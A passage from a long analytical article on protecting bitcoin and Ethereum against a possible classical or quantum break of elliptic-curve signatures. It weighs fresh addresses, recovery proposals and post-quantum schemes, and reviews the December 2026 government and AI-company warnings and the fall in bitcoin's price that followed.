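Bunker mode is therefore a defence for a period when someone can recover keys, but only slowly. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last. Babbush and colleagues quote the cryptographers' saying that "attacks always get better". Cutting the recovery time from a week to ten minutes takes a speed-up of about 1,000, which is small given that the attack on the smallest version of HAWK improved 67-million-fold in one step.

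The paper describes two possibilities for quantum computers. Trapped-ion or neutral-atom machines run 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting ones. If the slower machines come first, thieves could take coins with exposed keys well before they could intercept payments, and the paper recommends that the first response be to stop reusing keys. If superconducting machines come first, both kinds of theft become possible at about the same time. Fresh addresses may therefore protect coins less well against the quantum computers Drake had been warning about for months than against the slow classical break he described in October.

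An owner who had to spend during a fast break would still have some options. Babbush and colleagues mention private mempools, which send a payment directly to the people who assemble blocks instead of to the public queue. This hides the key from the public until the network has recorded the payment, but the owner has to trust the people assembling the blocks.

### What hidden coins would be worth

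Qureshi's point about prices is harder to answer, because hiding a key doesn't protect the price of bitcoin. On the night of 2 December, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare told people to assume that new AI discoveries affected any system using elliptic curves. Bitcoin was already falling, and it dropped by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Coins at fresh addresses lost as much value as any others, although nobody had stolen anything. A theft from Satoshi's addresses would presumably do far more damage.

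In a slow break, coins at fresh addresses would not necessarily become "worthless", because thieves couldn't steal and sell nearly all the other coins. If one cluster took a week to break each key, it would collect 50 bitcoin a week from Satoshi's addresses. Miners receive about 3,150 newly issued bitcoin a week, so selling the stolen coins would add less than 2% to the new supply. The danger to the price would be panic, and its severity would depend on whether people expected Bitcoin to replace its signatures before thieves stole much more.

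A thief who emptied one of the largest exchange addresses could flood the market, but the owners of those addresses can still move the coins. Each large holder who does so leaves less for thieves to sell, which helps support the price for everyone else. Qureshi's objection is a good one against a person who plans to move coins alone, but it is much weaker against Drake's plan, in which the largest holders move theirs first.

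The objection also changes the sums without settling them. The earlier threshold of one in a thousand, for a company that would spend 0.1% of its holdings on the move, assumed that the hidden coins would keep all their value. If they would keep a fraction f, the condition becomes

p × f > 0.1%.

If f is 10%, the company should move its coins if it thinks the chance of a break is above 1%. Moving them is pointless only if f is practically zero, and in that case there is also little point in holding bitcoin through a break.

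### How much of the exposed bitcoin could move

Some Bitcoin users replied to Drake that avoiding address reuse was ordinary practice, but the blockchain shows that many owners reuse addresses.

Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* separates coins whose address format shows the public key from coins whose owners revealed it by spending from an address and still keeping or receiving coins there. In the table, the May figures come from that study and the November figures from Jones's *Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (2026), with percentages converted into numbers of coins where necessary.

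| Millions of bitcoin | May 2026 | October 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed through reuse | 4.12 | 4.33 | about 5.19 |
| Exposed through address format | 1.92 | 1.94 | about 1.93 |
| Total exposed | 6.04 | 6.26 | 7.12 |
| Share of all bitcoin | 30.2% | 31% | 35.4% |

In October, when Drake gave his warning, address reuse accounted for about 69% of the exposed coins. If all those coins moved to fresh addresses, the exposed share of all bitcoin would fall from 31% to a little under 10%.

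That is a good first estimate of what a full migration could achieve, but it needs two corrections. First, some coins in an exposed format can move too. According to Babbush and colleagues, just over 1.7 million bitcoin sit in the early pay-to-public-key format, mostly untouched for many years. Most of the remaining 0.24 million or so must be in Taproot, and their owners can send them to an older type of address that hides the key. Moving them would raise the share that could be hidden to 73%. Second, some people who reused an address have died or lost their private keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million exposed bitcoin of all types may be dormant. If none of those move, a full migration could hide only 63%.

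Owners could move roughly two thirds of the exposed coins to fresh addresses, leaving the rest for whoever broke the signatures first. Drake's "Satoshi's shield" relied on those remaining coins, but they would also supply the sales that worried Qureshi.

Exchanges could make the biggest difference. In October, 57% of the bitcoin they held was exposed. Glassnode's study in May found huge differences between companies:

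- Robinhood and Bitfinex: 100% exposed
- Binance: 85%
- Grayscale, an investment company: about 50%
- Coinbase: 5%
- Fidelity and Cash App: about 2%
- The governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and El Salvador: 0%

Glassnode warns against reading these figures as a ranking of the companies' safety. They do show that a large exchange can keep most of its keys hidden, since Coinbase does. They also give context for Lindell's scorn. By this measure, his employer had nearly finished the kind of migration Drake was calling for, so it had little to gain from his proposal. The three trading platforms Drake named, by contrast, were among the most exposed.

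The warning had no visible effect in its first month. Between the October count and 10 November, exposure rose by about 860,000 bitcoin, all of it from address reuse. By then, exposed coins on exchanges made up 11.6% of all bitcoin, up from a little over 8% in May. One exchange can expose a very large balance by sending it to an address it has spent from before, so the rise need not mean that thousands of people ignored Drake. The exchange could reverse this just as quickly, since, according to Glassnode, "moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure".

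Moving coins to fresh addresses might be difficult for exchanges, however. Wise likened fresh addresses to deep cold storage, which suits savings better than the money an exchange pays out all day. Glassnode notes that exchanges manage far more complicated wallets than governments do. The share of exchanges' bitcoin with hidden keys fell from about 55% in 2018 to 45% in May. Buterin's caution about botched transfers applies especially to a company moving billions of dollars at once.

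### Keys that a wallet service already has

Zach Herbert, chief executive of the hardware-wallet maker Foundation, pointed out that someone who moves coins to an address that has never signed anything may still have given its public key to a company. None of the figures above account for this problem.

The cause is the extended public key, the string that lets software watch a whole wallet. It contains a public key Q and some additional data. To get the public key for address number i, the software hashes the contents of the string together with i to produce a number hᵢ, and computes

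Qᵢ = Q + hᵢG,

where G is the curve's shared starting point. This is a convenient design, because a shop can create a new address for every customer without keeping any private key on its website. But it works just as well for addresses that the owner has not used yet. Many wallet apps send the string to the company's server so that the server can look up balances. Anyone who obtains it can calculate the public key behind each fresh address in that account, although the blockchain shows only a hash.

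Herbert's warning applies to Drake's promise that the new address could come from the same seed phrase. This is still possible with some care. Most wallets can create a second account from the same seed phrase, with a separate extended public key that nobody can calculate from the first. The owner then has to keep the new extended public key private, for example by checking balances with software on their own computer. A person who presses "new address" in the old account is protected only from thieves who do not have that account's extended public key.

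That still gives some protection, since a thief would need the company's records as well as a way to break the curve. But companies lose customer records fairly often, and a string someone copied years ago would still work today. Glassnode counts only keys visible on the blockchain, so it would class these coins as safe, and its figures are a lower limit on how many public keys a determined thief could find.

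### What would fail anyway

Taylor Monahan, a security specialist at the Ethereum wallet company MetaMask, argued that a general break would ruin far more than crypto. Lindell had said much the same about banks and software updates. The argument has some force as an objection to fresh addresses, because Alice's private key is on a device that runs software. If criminals could forge the signature on an update to that software, they could take the key without seeing her address.

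Moving the coins can still be a worthwhile precaution even if it doesn't work in every disaster. It achieves nothing if there is no break, and probably nothing if all digital security collapses. It helps in the cases between these, such as a slow break or one that affects Bitcoin's curve but not the curves that banks use. Drake's own example is one of these cases.

Eli Ben-Sasson said that Ethereum users would need new wallets and that other parts of Ethereum would fail too. He is chief executive of StarkWare, which develops hash-based technology for blockchains, so he would probably benefit if the industry moved away from elliptic curves.

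The disagreement is partly about what "wallet" means. Drake was right that people can keep the same app and seed phrase. But tokens and permissions are tied to the old Ethereum address, so moving is a lot like setting up a new wallet.

Ben-Sasson's case is stronger on the other parts. *No quantum threat yet, but crypto must prepare now*, a University of California, Santa Barbara summary of a paper from Coinbase's advisory board, notes that Ethereum is also exposed through its validators' signatures. Validators lock up ether and vote on which blocks to accept. Each one signs a vote about every six minutes, so it cannot keep its public key hidden behind a hash. Drake knew this, because the paper he co-authored with Babbush has sections on Ethereum's validators, administrators' keys and the system that checks whether data is available.

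How much this matters depends on how quickly an attacker can break keys. According to Babbush and colleagues, an attacker who controlled more than half of the validators could rewrite long stretches of Ethereum's history. But Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, and at a week per key, a single cluster would need thousands of years to break half of their keys. Validators also use a different elliptic curve from ordinary accounts, so a break of secp256k1 would not automatically affect them.

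Administrators' keys are a more serious weakness in a slow break. Many tokens have an administrator who can create new units or change the rules. A thief who spent a week breaking the right key could ruin a token for all its holders, including those who had moved to fresh addresses. Administrators can also move their powers to a fresh address, and there are few enough of them to do it quickly, but they would have to move again after every use. Validators can't do this, and protecting them would require changing Ethereum itself.

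## What longer-term protections did the critics and Drake propose?

In April 2026, six months before Lindell called Drake's warning FUD, Coinbase's advisory board published a position paper on quantum computers that the two men had written with four others. According to the summary on the PostQuantum.com page *Quantum Security & PQC*, the board described the threat as "not imminent" but "clearly on the horizon". It thought the debate over exact dates "largely irrelevant" because blockchains should start planning their migration at once.

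The two men already agreed that Bitcoin and Ethereum need new signatures, and the October dispute was about the deadline. In the interview *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), Drake gave 2032 as his personal date for Q-day and said he wanted Ethereum to be ready by 2029. If Q-day came in 2032, a three-year migration could start as late as 2029. If a classical break came in 2028, the migration should have started by 2025, and only an emergency measure could still help.

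Adam Back, who had dismissed the warning as a "fud-burger", said on 2 December that faster adoption of quantum-resistant encryption might be justified but that signatures seemed less urgent, according to EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). This ranking makes sense in general, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken, whereas nobody can forge a signature until the signature scheme is broken. But Bitcoin can't change its signatures as quickly as a website, which can replace its signing key in an afternoon.

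### Qureshi's Cryptographic Recovery Mode

Qureshi, who thought that moving coins to fresh addresses would achieve little, proposed an emergency procedure that he called Cryptographic Recovery Mode. For Alice, it would work like this:

1. While ECDSA is still secure, she registers a hash-based backup key for her account.
2. Somebody finds that ECDSA is broken.
3. The network's validators force accounts into recovery, so that an ECDSA signature is no longer enough to move money.
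4. Alice proves with her backup key that the account is hers, and regains control of it.

The simplest kind of hash-based key, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s and which uses no elliptic curve, would be enough for this. Alice's wallet picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes their hashes. To sign a message, it hashes the message to 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes.

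A Lamport key is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the numbers and let a forger combine them into a new signature. That is a serious nuisance for daily payments but hardly matters for a backup that Alice expects to use once or never. She needs to publish only a 32-byte hash of the list in advance.

This avoids several problems with bunker mode. Alice's tokens and permissions stay at her old address, she can reuse that address as often as she likes, and she has no large transfer to get wrong. The weakness is that the first two steps must happen in order. After a break, a thief who had computed Alice's private key could register a backup in her name, so only registrations from before the break would count.

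#### Who declares the emergency

Validators would have to agree that ECDSA had failed, perhaps based on a few thefts that looked exactly like ordinary payments. Validators vote with signatures that rely on a different elliptic curve, so a break that worked on both curves would let an attacker forge their votes too.

In 2016, Ethereum's users agreed on an emergency rule change to reverse a theft of 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The change took about five weeks, and a minority who objected kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. In five weeks, a thief who needed a week per key would have broken five keys with one cluster, while one who needed nine minutes per key would have broken about 5,600.

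A tripwire could make the decision faster. The network could publish a public key made by hashing a sentence to a point on the curve, so that nobody knows the private key. If a valid signature for that key ever appeared, recovery would start automatically. A thief would have no reason to trigger it, but an honest AI company could do so without revealing its method. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reported a similar idea from Drake, who said that a disclosure could show that a break is possible without revealing how it works. He estimated that public open-weight models were about nine months behind the best unreleased ones, which might give networks that long to migrate.

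#### Owners who never registered

A false alarm would lock out everyone without a backup. In a real emergency, the network would have to choose between freezing those accounts and leaving them open to theft.

Many of them may have a third option, a rescue based on seed phrases that Buterin outlined in 2024. Most wallets compute their private keys from the phrase with a hash function, so a thief who has worked out a private key still doesn't know the phrase. The owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know the phrase without revealing it. This wouldn't help Satoshi, whose coins are older than seed phrases. It might not help an exchange either, if several computers generated its keys jointly and no seed ever existed.

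#### Whether Bitcoin could adopt it

Bitcoin has no validators who could vote. Its users would have to install software with new rules, and they are slow to agree on rule changes. Taproot took 22 months from numbered proposal to activation, and it was much less controversial than freezing people's money would be.

The technical obstacle is smaller, because requiring a backup proof in addition to the usual signature only makes the rules stricter, and Bitcoin can do that without forcing every computer to upgrade at the same time. Bitcoin developers have discussed something very close to Qureshi's first step. In *Post Quantum Recovery Of Hashed Addresses With No Confiscatory Risk* (2026), a contribution to that discussion, an owner signs a new quantum-safe key with the old one and adds a timestamp to prove that the signing happened before a deadline. The signatures needed later could be as small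 as about 580 bytes.

The deadline is supposed to fall before a capable quantum computer exists. Nobody can set such a deadline for a mathematical discovery, so an owner who takes Drake's warning seriously would have to make the timestamp now, which costs almost nothing, before Bitcoin has adopted a rule to honour it.

### Coinbase's wish list for Bitcoin

Coinbase published its views on Bitcoin's transition on 13 October. It said that changing Bitcoin's rules and moving everyone's funds could each take several years, according to Faridi (2026), in *Coinbase Shares Technical Priorities For Bitcoin (BTC) Post- Quantum Computing Transition*. If so, the nine months Drake hoped for would not be nearly enough. Torpey lists the seven things the company asked for:

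- a design that separates the container holding the coins from the signature scheme, so that developers can add or replace schemes later
- a staged transition, in which either an old key or a post-quantum key could spend the same coins
- signatures that work with multiparty computation, which Coinbase uses to split its keys
- preparations that start well before a capable quantum computer arrives
- a "stateless" signature option, which doesn't require a wallet to remember what it has signed
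- robust software
- a path for wallets that migrate late.

Coinbase holds about 5% of all bitcoin for its customers, but it presented the list as "an input to an open discussion". Daodu (2026), in *Coinbase Says Bitcoin Needs Years to Prepare for Quantum Computers*, points out that the list sets no deadlines, specifies no signature scheme and does not bind any developer or miner.

The company also thought a decision on Satoshi's coins could wait. It called old exposed funds "a separate governance and engineering problem" and wanted to offer protection first to owners willing to upgrade. But in April, according to UCSB, its advisory board had recommended that each blockchain decide early whether to freeze, revoke or leave such assets, and announce its decision.

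Separating the two questions is sensible because an argument about Satoshi's property could delay a useful upgrade for years. How long the decision can wait depends on how quickly an attacker can break each key. A single attacker would need centuries to empty Satoshi's addresses at a week per key, but only 125 days at nine minutes per key.

Several proposals for these coins already exist. BIP-361, a draft co-written by Jameson Lopp of the storage company Casa, would first stop people sending money to vulnerable addresses and later block spending from them unless the owner used a quantum-safe rescue method. Another, Hourglass, would cap how much of the vulnerable money could move in each block. In June Coinbase's board compared these with a scheme for private timestamped claims and found that Bitcoin could adopt all three together, according to the news site Zippfeed. Hourglass most directly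 addresses Qureshi's fear that thieves would flood the market, since it would slow their sales even if it didn't stop the thefts.

Coinbase's custody plan, announced before Drake's warning, doesn't depend on any one of these outcomes. Bitcoin Magazine reported that the company promised an automated signing system within a year that could protect customers' coins as soon as a blockchain adopted a post-quantum scheme. The plan combines secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor, with threshold cryptography, which requires a minimum number of key-holders to take part. But Coinbase can't use post-quantum signatures on a network that doesn't accept them. On 29 October Armstrong said that work on the custody systems had begun and that he hoped Bitcoin's participants would agree on proposals within a couple of quarters. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Starts Post-Quantum Custody Work as Bitcoin Awaits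 an Upgrade Path* (2026) reported that the participants hadn't chosen an upgrade path or a date.

### What BIP-360 would change

BIP-360, by Beast, Heilman and Duke, proposes a new type of Bitcoin address called Pay-to-Merkle-Root. It is still a draft and has at least one rival proposal, P2TRv2.

A Taproot address contains a public key and can also commit to a tree of alternative spending conditions. BIP-360 would remove the key, so the address would contain only the tree's Merkle root, a single hash that covers all the conditions. To spend, the owner reveals one condition, satisfies it and shows that it belongs to the tree, without revealing the others.

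BIP-360 would give people the flexibility of Taproot without revealing a public key while their coins sit unspent, but it would protect them only against long-exposure attacks. It doesn't add a post-quantum signature scheme, so each payment would still reveal an ordinary public key. Coins at existing addresses would stay as exposed as they are now until their owners moved them. Someone who already keeps bitcoin at a fresh hashed address would gain almost nothing at first.

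The tree is more useful as preparation for a later upgrade. If Bitcoin adds a post-quantum scheme in a second step, Alice could put an ordinary key in one branch and a post-quantum key in another, which is the arrangement Coinbase wants. She would use the small, cheap signature while it was safe. In an emergency, Bitcoin's users could disable the ordinary branch, and she could still spend with the post-quantum key. That amounts to Qureshi's recovery mode with the backup key already inside the address.

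Until someone disables the old branch, though, an address that either key can open is weaker than one with a single key. If each scheme has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 2%. Requiring both signatures would cut the chance of losing the coins to 0.01%. The true figure would be higher, because a mathematician or machine able to break one scheme would be more likely to break the other. Requiring both would also make every payment take up as much data as a post-quantum one.

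Some protection is already possible without changing Bitcoin's rules. In August a researcher at StarkWare sent the first quantum-resistant transaction on Bitcoin's main network, though Torpey considers the method an emergency measure rather than a full solution.

### Drake's PQAI upgrade

Drake wanted Ethereum to stop using elliptic curves altogether. The proposed upgrade, reported under the name PQAI, would replace three components with ones that depend only on hash functions.

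| What it does | Ethereum uses now | PQAI would use |
|---|---|---|
| Authorises users' payments | ECDSA | Signatures based on the hash function Keccak |
| Combines validators' votes | BLS signatures | Hash-only proofs from a system called leanVM |
| Lets computers check that data is available without downloading all of it | KZG commitments | Hash-based sampling |

The signatures on validators' votes are the hardest to replace. The curve behind BLS signatures lets a computer add thousands of them together into one 96-byte signature, but hash-based signatures can't be combined this way. If 500,000 validators each voted once every 32 slots (the 12-second periods in which Ethereum adds a block), and each signature took 3,000 bytes, the signatures alone would total about 47 megabytes per slot. LeanVM would produce a short proof that someone had checked all of them correctly, and the other computers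 would verify that proof instead of every signature. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) notes a concern in the draft proposal that producing these proofs could become concentrated among operators with powerful hardware.

Drake's warning, or the results that prompted it, seems to have changed the Foundation's priorities. On 23 November it made protection against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an AI-written report. By two days later, its researchers had settled on Keccak, which Ethereum already uses, as the single hash function for the upgrade, according to Danga's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026), which doesn't name a rival. Earlier designs had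 favoured Poseidon, a newer hash function whose algebraic structure makes proofs require less computation. That structure is a reason to prefer Keccak if the worry is that AI could exploit it.

The timetable is ambitious. The Ethereum Foundation post-quantum team's roadmap describes a migration "over years". It places support for checking post-quantum signatures in an upgrade labelled J* and the bundling of users' signatures in M*, three upgrades later. PQAI targets I*, the upgrade before J*, and Drake said that developers could move it forward again to Hegota. But in mid-November the draft specification for bundling users' signatures still listed its reference implementation as "TBD", according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026). Drake also wants every implementation formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a proof that the code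 does what it should. This is a wise precaution for software that protects so much money, but it is another reason to doubt that Ethereum will finish before his window of 2027 to 2028 opens.

### Hashes or lattices

Any post-quantum signature would end the dependence on elliptic curves, and with it the risk that a quantum computer or new mathematics could break them. But "post-quantum" means only that a scheme should resist known quantum attacks. HAWK was meant to be post-quantum too, and an AI model halved its key strength on ordinary computers. The Ethereum group Ethlabs argued in November that defences designed around quantum computers cover only part of the risk because AI could speed up cryptanalysis (EconoTimes, *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority*, 2026).

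NIST standardised one scheme of each main kind in 2024. ML-DSA depends on the belief that certain short combinations of points are hard to find in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a very large number of dimensions. Its lattices have a repeating structure, which keeps the keys small. SLH-DSA depends only on its hash function. A breakthrough on lattices would break only ML-DSA, but a complete failure of hash functions would break both schemes, because ML-DSA also hashes each message before signing it.

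That makes SLH-DSA the safer choice, but its signatures are very large. The last column of the table shows roughly how many simple payments, with one input and two outputs, would fit in a Bitcoin block at the current size limit.

| Scheme | Signature, bytes | Public key, bytes | Payments per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 | 33 | about 7,100 |
| ML-DSA-44 (lattice) | 2,420 | 1,312 | about 950 |
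| SLH-DSA-128s (hash, small version) | 7,856 | 32 | about 480 |
| SLH-DSA-128f (hash, fast version) | 17,088 | 32 | about 230 |

Even the lattice scheme would cut Bitcoin's capacity by a factor of more than seven, and the hash-based schemes would cut it by a factor of 15 to 30. The fast version of SLH-DSA still takes about 1,000 times as long to sign as ECDSA, according to the Coinbase paper quoted in *Coinbase Explores Post-Quantum Encryption For Blockchain*.

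SLH-DSA signatures are so large because the scheme is stateless, meaning a wallet doesn't have to remember which keys it has used. Instead, it picks from an enormous number of small keys in a tree, in a way that makes dangerous reuse extremely unlikely. A wallet that keeps count can use much smaller signatures. SHRINCS, which Back's company Blockstream proposed for Bitcoin, needs as little as 324 bytes, and about 5,000 payments signed this way would fit in a block. If the owner loses count, for example by restoring an old backup, the wallet switches to a larger stateless signature, which Fidelity Digital Assets describes as intended mainly for recovery. This compromise works well for a person with one hardware wallet but less well for an exchange with many machines signing at once, which probably explains why Coinbase asked for a stateless option.

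Multiparty computation, Lindell's specialty, is a further problem for exchanges. Ivezic (2026), in *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements*, considers it the hardest item on Coinbase's list. Elliptic-curve signatures suit it because their structure, which Drake regards as a danger, lets several computers each do part of the arithmetic and add the results. A hash function lacks this structure, so computing one jointly without revealing the input takes much more work.

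For most software, the smaller scheme is a reasonable choice. Five days after Drake's warning, Valsorda (2026) recommended ML-DSA-44 to developers in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, and said there was now a consensus that the transition must finish by 2029. A website can change its signatures again if someone later weakens lattices, but Bitcoin might need years to do so. That is a strong reason for Bitcoin to accept the larger hash-based signatures, or at least to have a hash-based backup in place. Drake thought NIST might have chosen different schemes if Anthropic's November result on structured lattices had come out during NIST's competition.

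## Did the December 2026 government warning prove the critics wrong?

On 2 December 2026, eight weeks after Drake's warning, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. No official or company has said publicly that ECDSA or Bitcoin's curve is affected, so the announcement did not prove the critics wrong about Bitcoin. It did show that some of them had relied too much on the lack of published attacks.

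### What the agencies and companies announced

The NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) signed the main statement. In the version the NSA released, they wrote that American companies had recently disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that AI's recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away, and the agencies did not elaborate.

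On the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It sounded more worried here. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as writing that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both descriptions can be right, because these networks have a reason for haste that doesn't apply to Bitcoin's signatures: adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and a military secret may have to last for decades.

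Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare". Some advice from the NSA was due anyway, because a deadline in its own migration plan fell on 1 January, as Otto (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. But the deadline doesn't explain why the agencies brought up new discoveries. According to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes, British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, and they too saw no immediate threat.

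Late that night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice. In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the eight companies supported a move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms "as soon as possible" and promised to help, but did not mention AI or any discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details on 5 December. Anthropic said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses have always existed and are in the underlying mathematics rather than the code. Both companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

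Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear whether the government meant Anthropic's November papers on lattices. The two companies later said that the agencies had been referring to their unpublished findings, which were unrelated to those papers.

| Announcement | Who found something | What is affected | How urgent it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies, 2 December | Unnamed American AI companies | "Some cryptography currently in use" | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
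| NSA advice to operators, 2 December | Unnamed "frontier" AI companies | "Some cryptographic systems currently in use" | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing |
| Eight technology companies, 2 December | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Migrate "as soon as possible" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | No immediate threat to the public |

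The signatories did not say which systems the findings affect, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, or how much work an attack takes, so outsiders could not compare the findings with the break Drake described. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The two companies also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third group could probably find them too, so secrecy would not be a defence for long. The companies seem to have had something like this in mind when they noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

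### Clues in the NSA's list

With so little information, people searched the NSA's technical guidance for hints. The agency told operators to list every place where they use cryptography and to flag certain methods. According to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, these include the EdDSA signature scheme, cryptography based on pairings, and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Bitcoin uses one of the flagged curves, and Ethereum's validators use signatures based on pairings.

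Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered the bounty for the NSA's seeds, concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bitcoin's curve is the same size, so his conclusion would matter a great deal to bitcoin owners if it were right. He also thought that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a leap in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned such a leap.

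The NSA has not confirmed any of this, and there is a more ordinary explanation for the list. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the flagged methods was approved for national security systems when the warning came out, and that the agency did not describe them as broken or weakened. It had dropped P-256 from its approved set in 2015. So the list might have looked much the same if the AI companies had found nothing. The urgency was new in December, and the agency attributed it partly to the discoveries without connecting them to any item on the list.

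Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, knew more than Valsorda. He wrote on X that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that Cloudflare could not yet share all the details. He replied to a question, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

Prince's sentence makes more sense as a planning rule for engineers, who lose little by assuming the worst, than as a literal statement or a leak. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and the P-384 curve as stopgaps for systems that can't upgrade yet, which would be reckless if RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography had already been broken. Prince also suggested that "post-AI", a term Drake had used in October, might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards.

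Companies' behaviour is a little more informative than their hints, because migrating early costs money. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선* (채, 2026) reports that in March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. By comparison, President Trump's June executive order gave the most important federal systems until 2030 to replace their encryption keys and until 2031 to replace their signatures.

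These dates suggest that the companies with the best information see a real risk within a year or two. The dates don't show which system the companies are worried about, because anyone replacing old public-key cryptography for any reason would replace most of it at the same time.

### The reported request to pause

On 3 December The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. At the time, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

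Later reports disagree about whether every laboratory complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote on 6 December that this was unclear, but Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Its sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

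Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing a model's cryptographic abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That reads like an objection to a pause, but we can't tell from it whether the companies had agreed to one.

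The government's worry is also understandable. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. If the method were published, China wouldn't need to steal it. But secrecy also keeps the information from people like Alice, who must decide whether to move their coins and whose money depends on a public network that the NSA does not run.

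The NSA may want more than a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people who said the agency was considering "sweeping restrictions" on such research at AI companies. The proposals include requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work, giving the NSA a first look at important results, and limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI.

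### Coinbase's Code Red and the fall in bitcoin's price

Coinbase's head of cryptography had called Drake's warning FUD, but on 3 December the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, declared a "Code Red". Roberts reports that Armstrong said Coinbase had been preparing for years but wanted to speed up because further discoveries might bring the danger closer.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Coinbase had been preparing for quantum computers all along, and by December it had a government warning to act on, which Drake could not offer in October. Still, Armstrong was responding to a possibility, not a known attack on Bitcoin. Drake had asked companies to prepare for such possibilities, while Lindell's complaint about missing evidence seemed to rule out doing so.

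Crypto executives objected to Prince's remark about elliptic curves, and Lindell pushed back in another widely shared post on X. The objection to Prince was fair, though limited. He had used a term that covers Bitcoin's signatures without saying whether he knew anything about Bitcoin, on a night when Bitcoin owners were already frightened.

Bitcoin fell by nearly 15%, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000, its lowest price in two years, before recovering slightly on Thursday afternoon. In October it had traded at about $82,000, so about $22,000 of the roughly $31,000 drop since then came before the government's announcement. It would be wrong to blame the whole slump on fears about AI and cryptography.

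The last part of the fall was still large. If traders had previously ignored the possibility of a break and thought one would destroy 90% of bitcoin's value, a 15% drop would mean they now saw a one-in-six chance of it. Nothing published supported such a number, and some people were presumably selling because they expected others to sell. The price reflected traders' alarm, and traders knew no more about the findings than anyone else outside the companies and governments involved.

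Things got worse when four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoin, worth more than $10 million in all. Drake had predicted that thieves would begin with early addresses holding exactly that amount. No one could rule out theft from the transactions alone, but the coins went to newer and more secure types of address, and Roberts took this as a sign that a longtime holder was looking for safety. That explanation is much more likely. One early miner with four old keys could easily have moved all the coins after reading the news, whereas a thief would have had to break four keys and then use them just when the transfers would attract the most suspicion.

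### Was there really no evidence?

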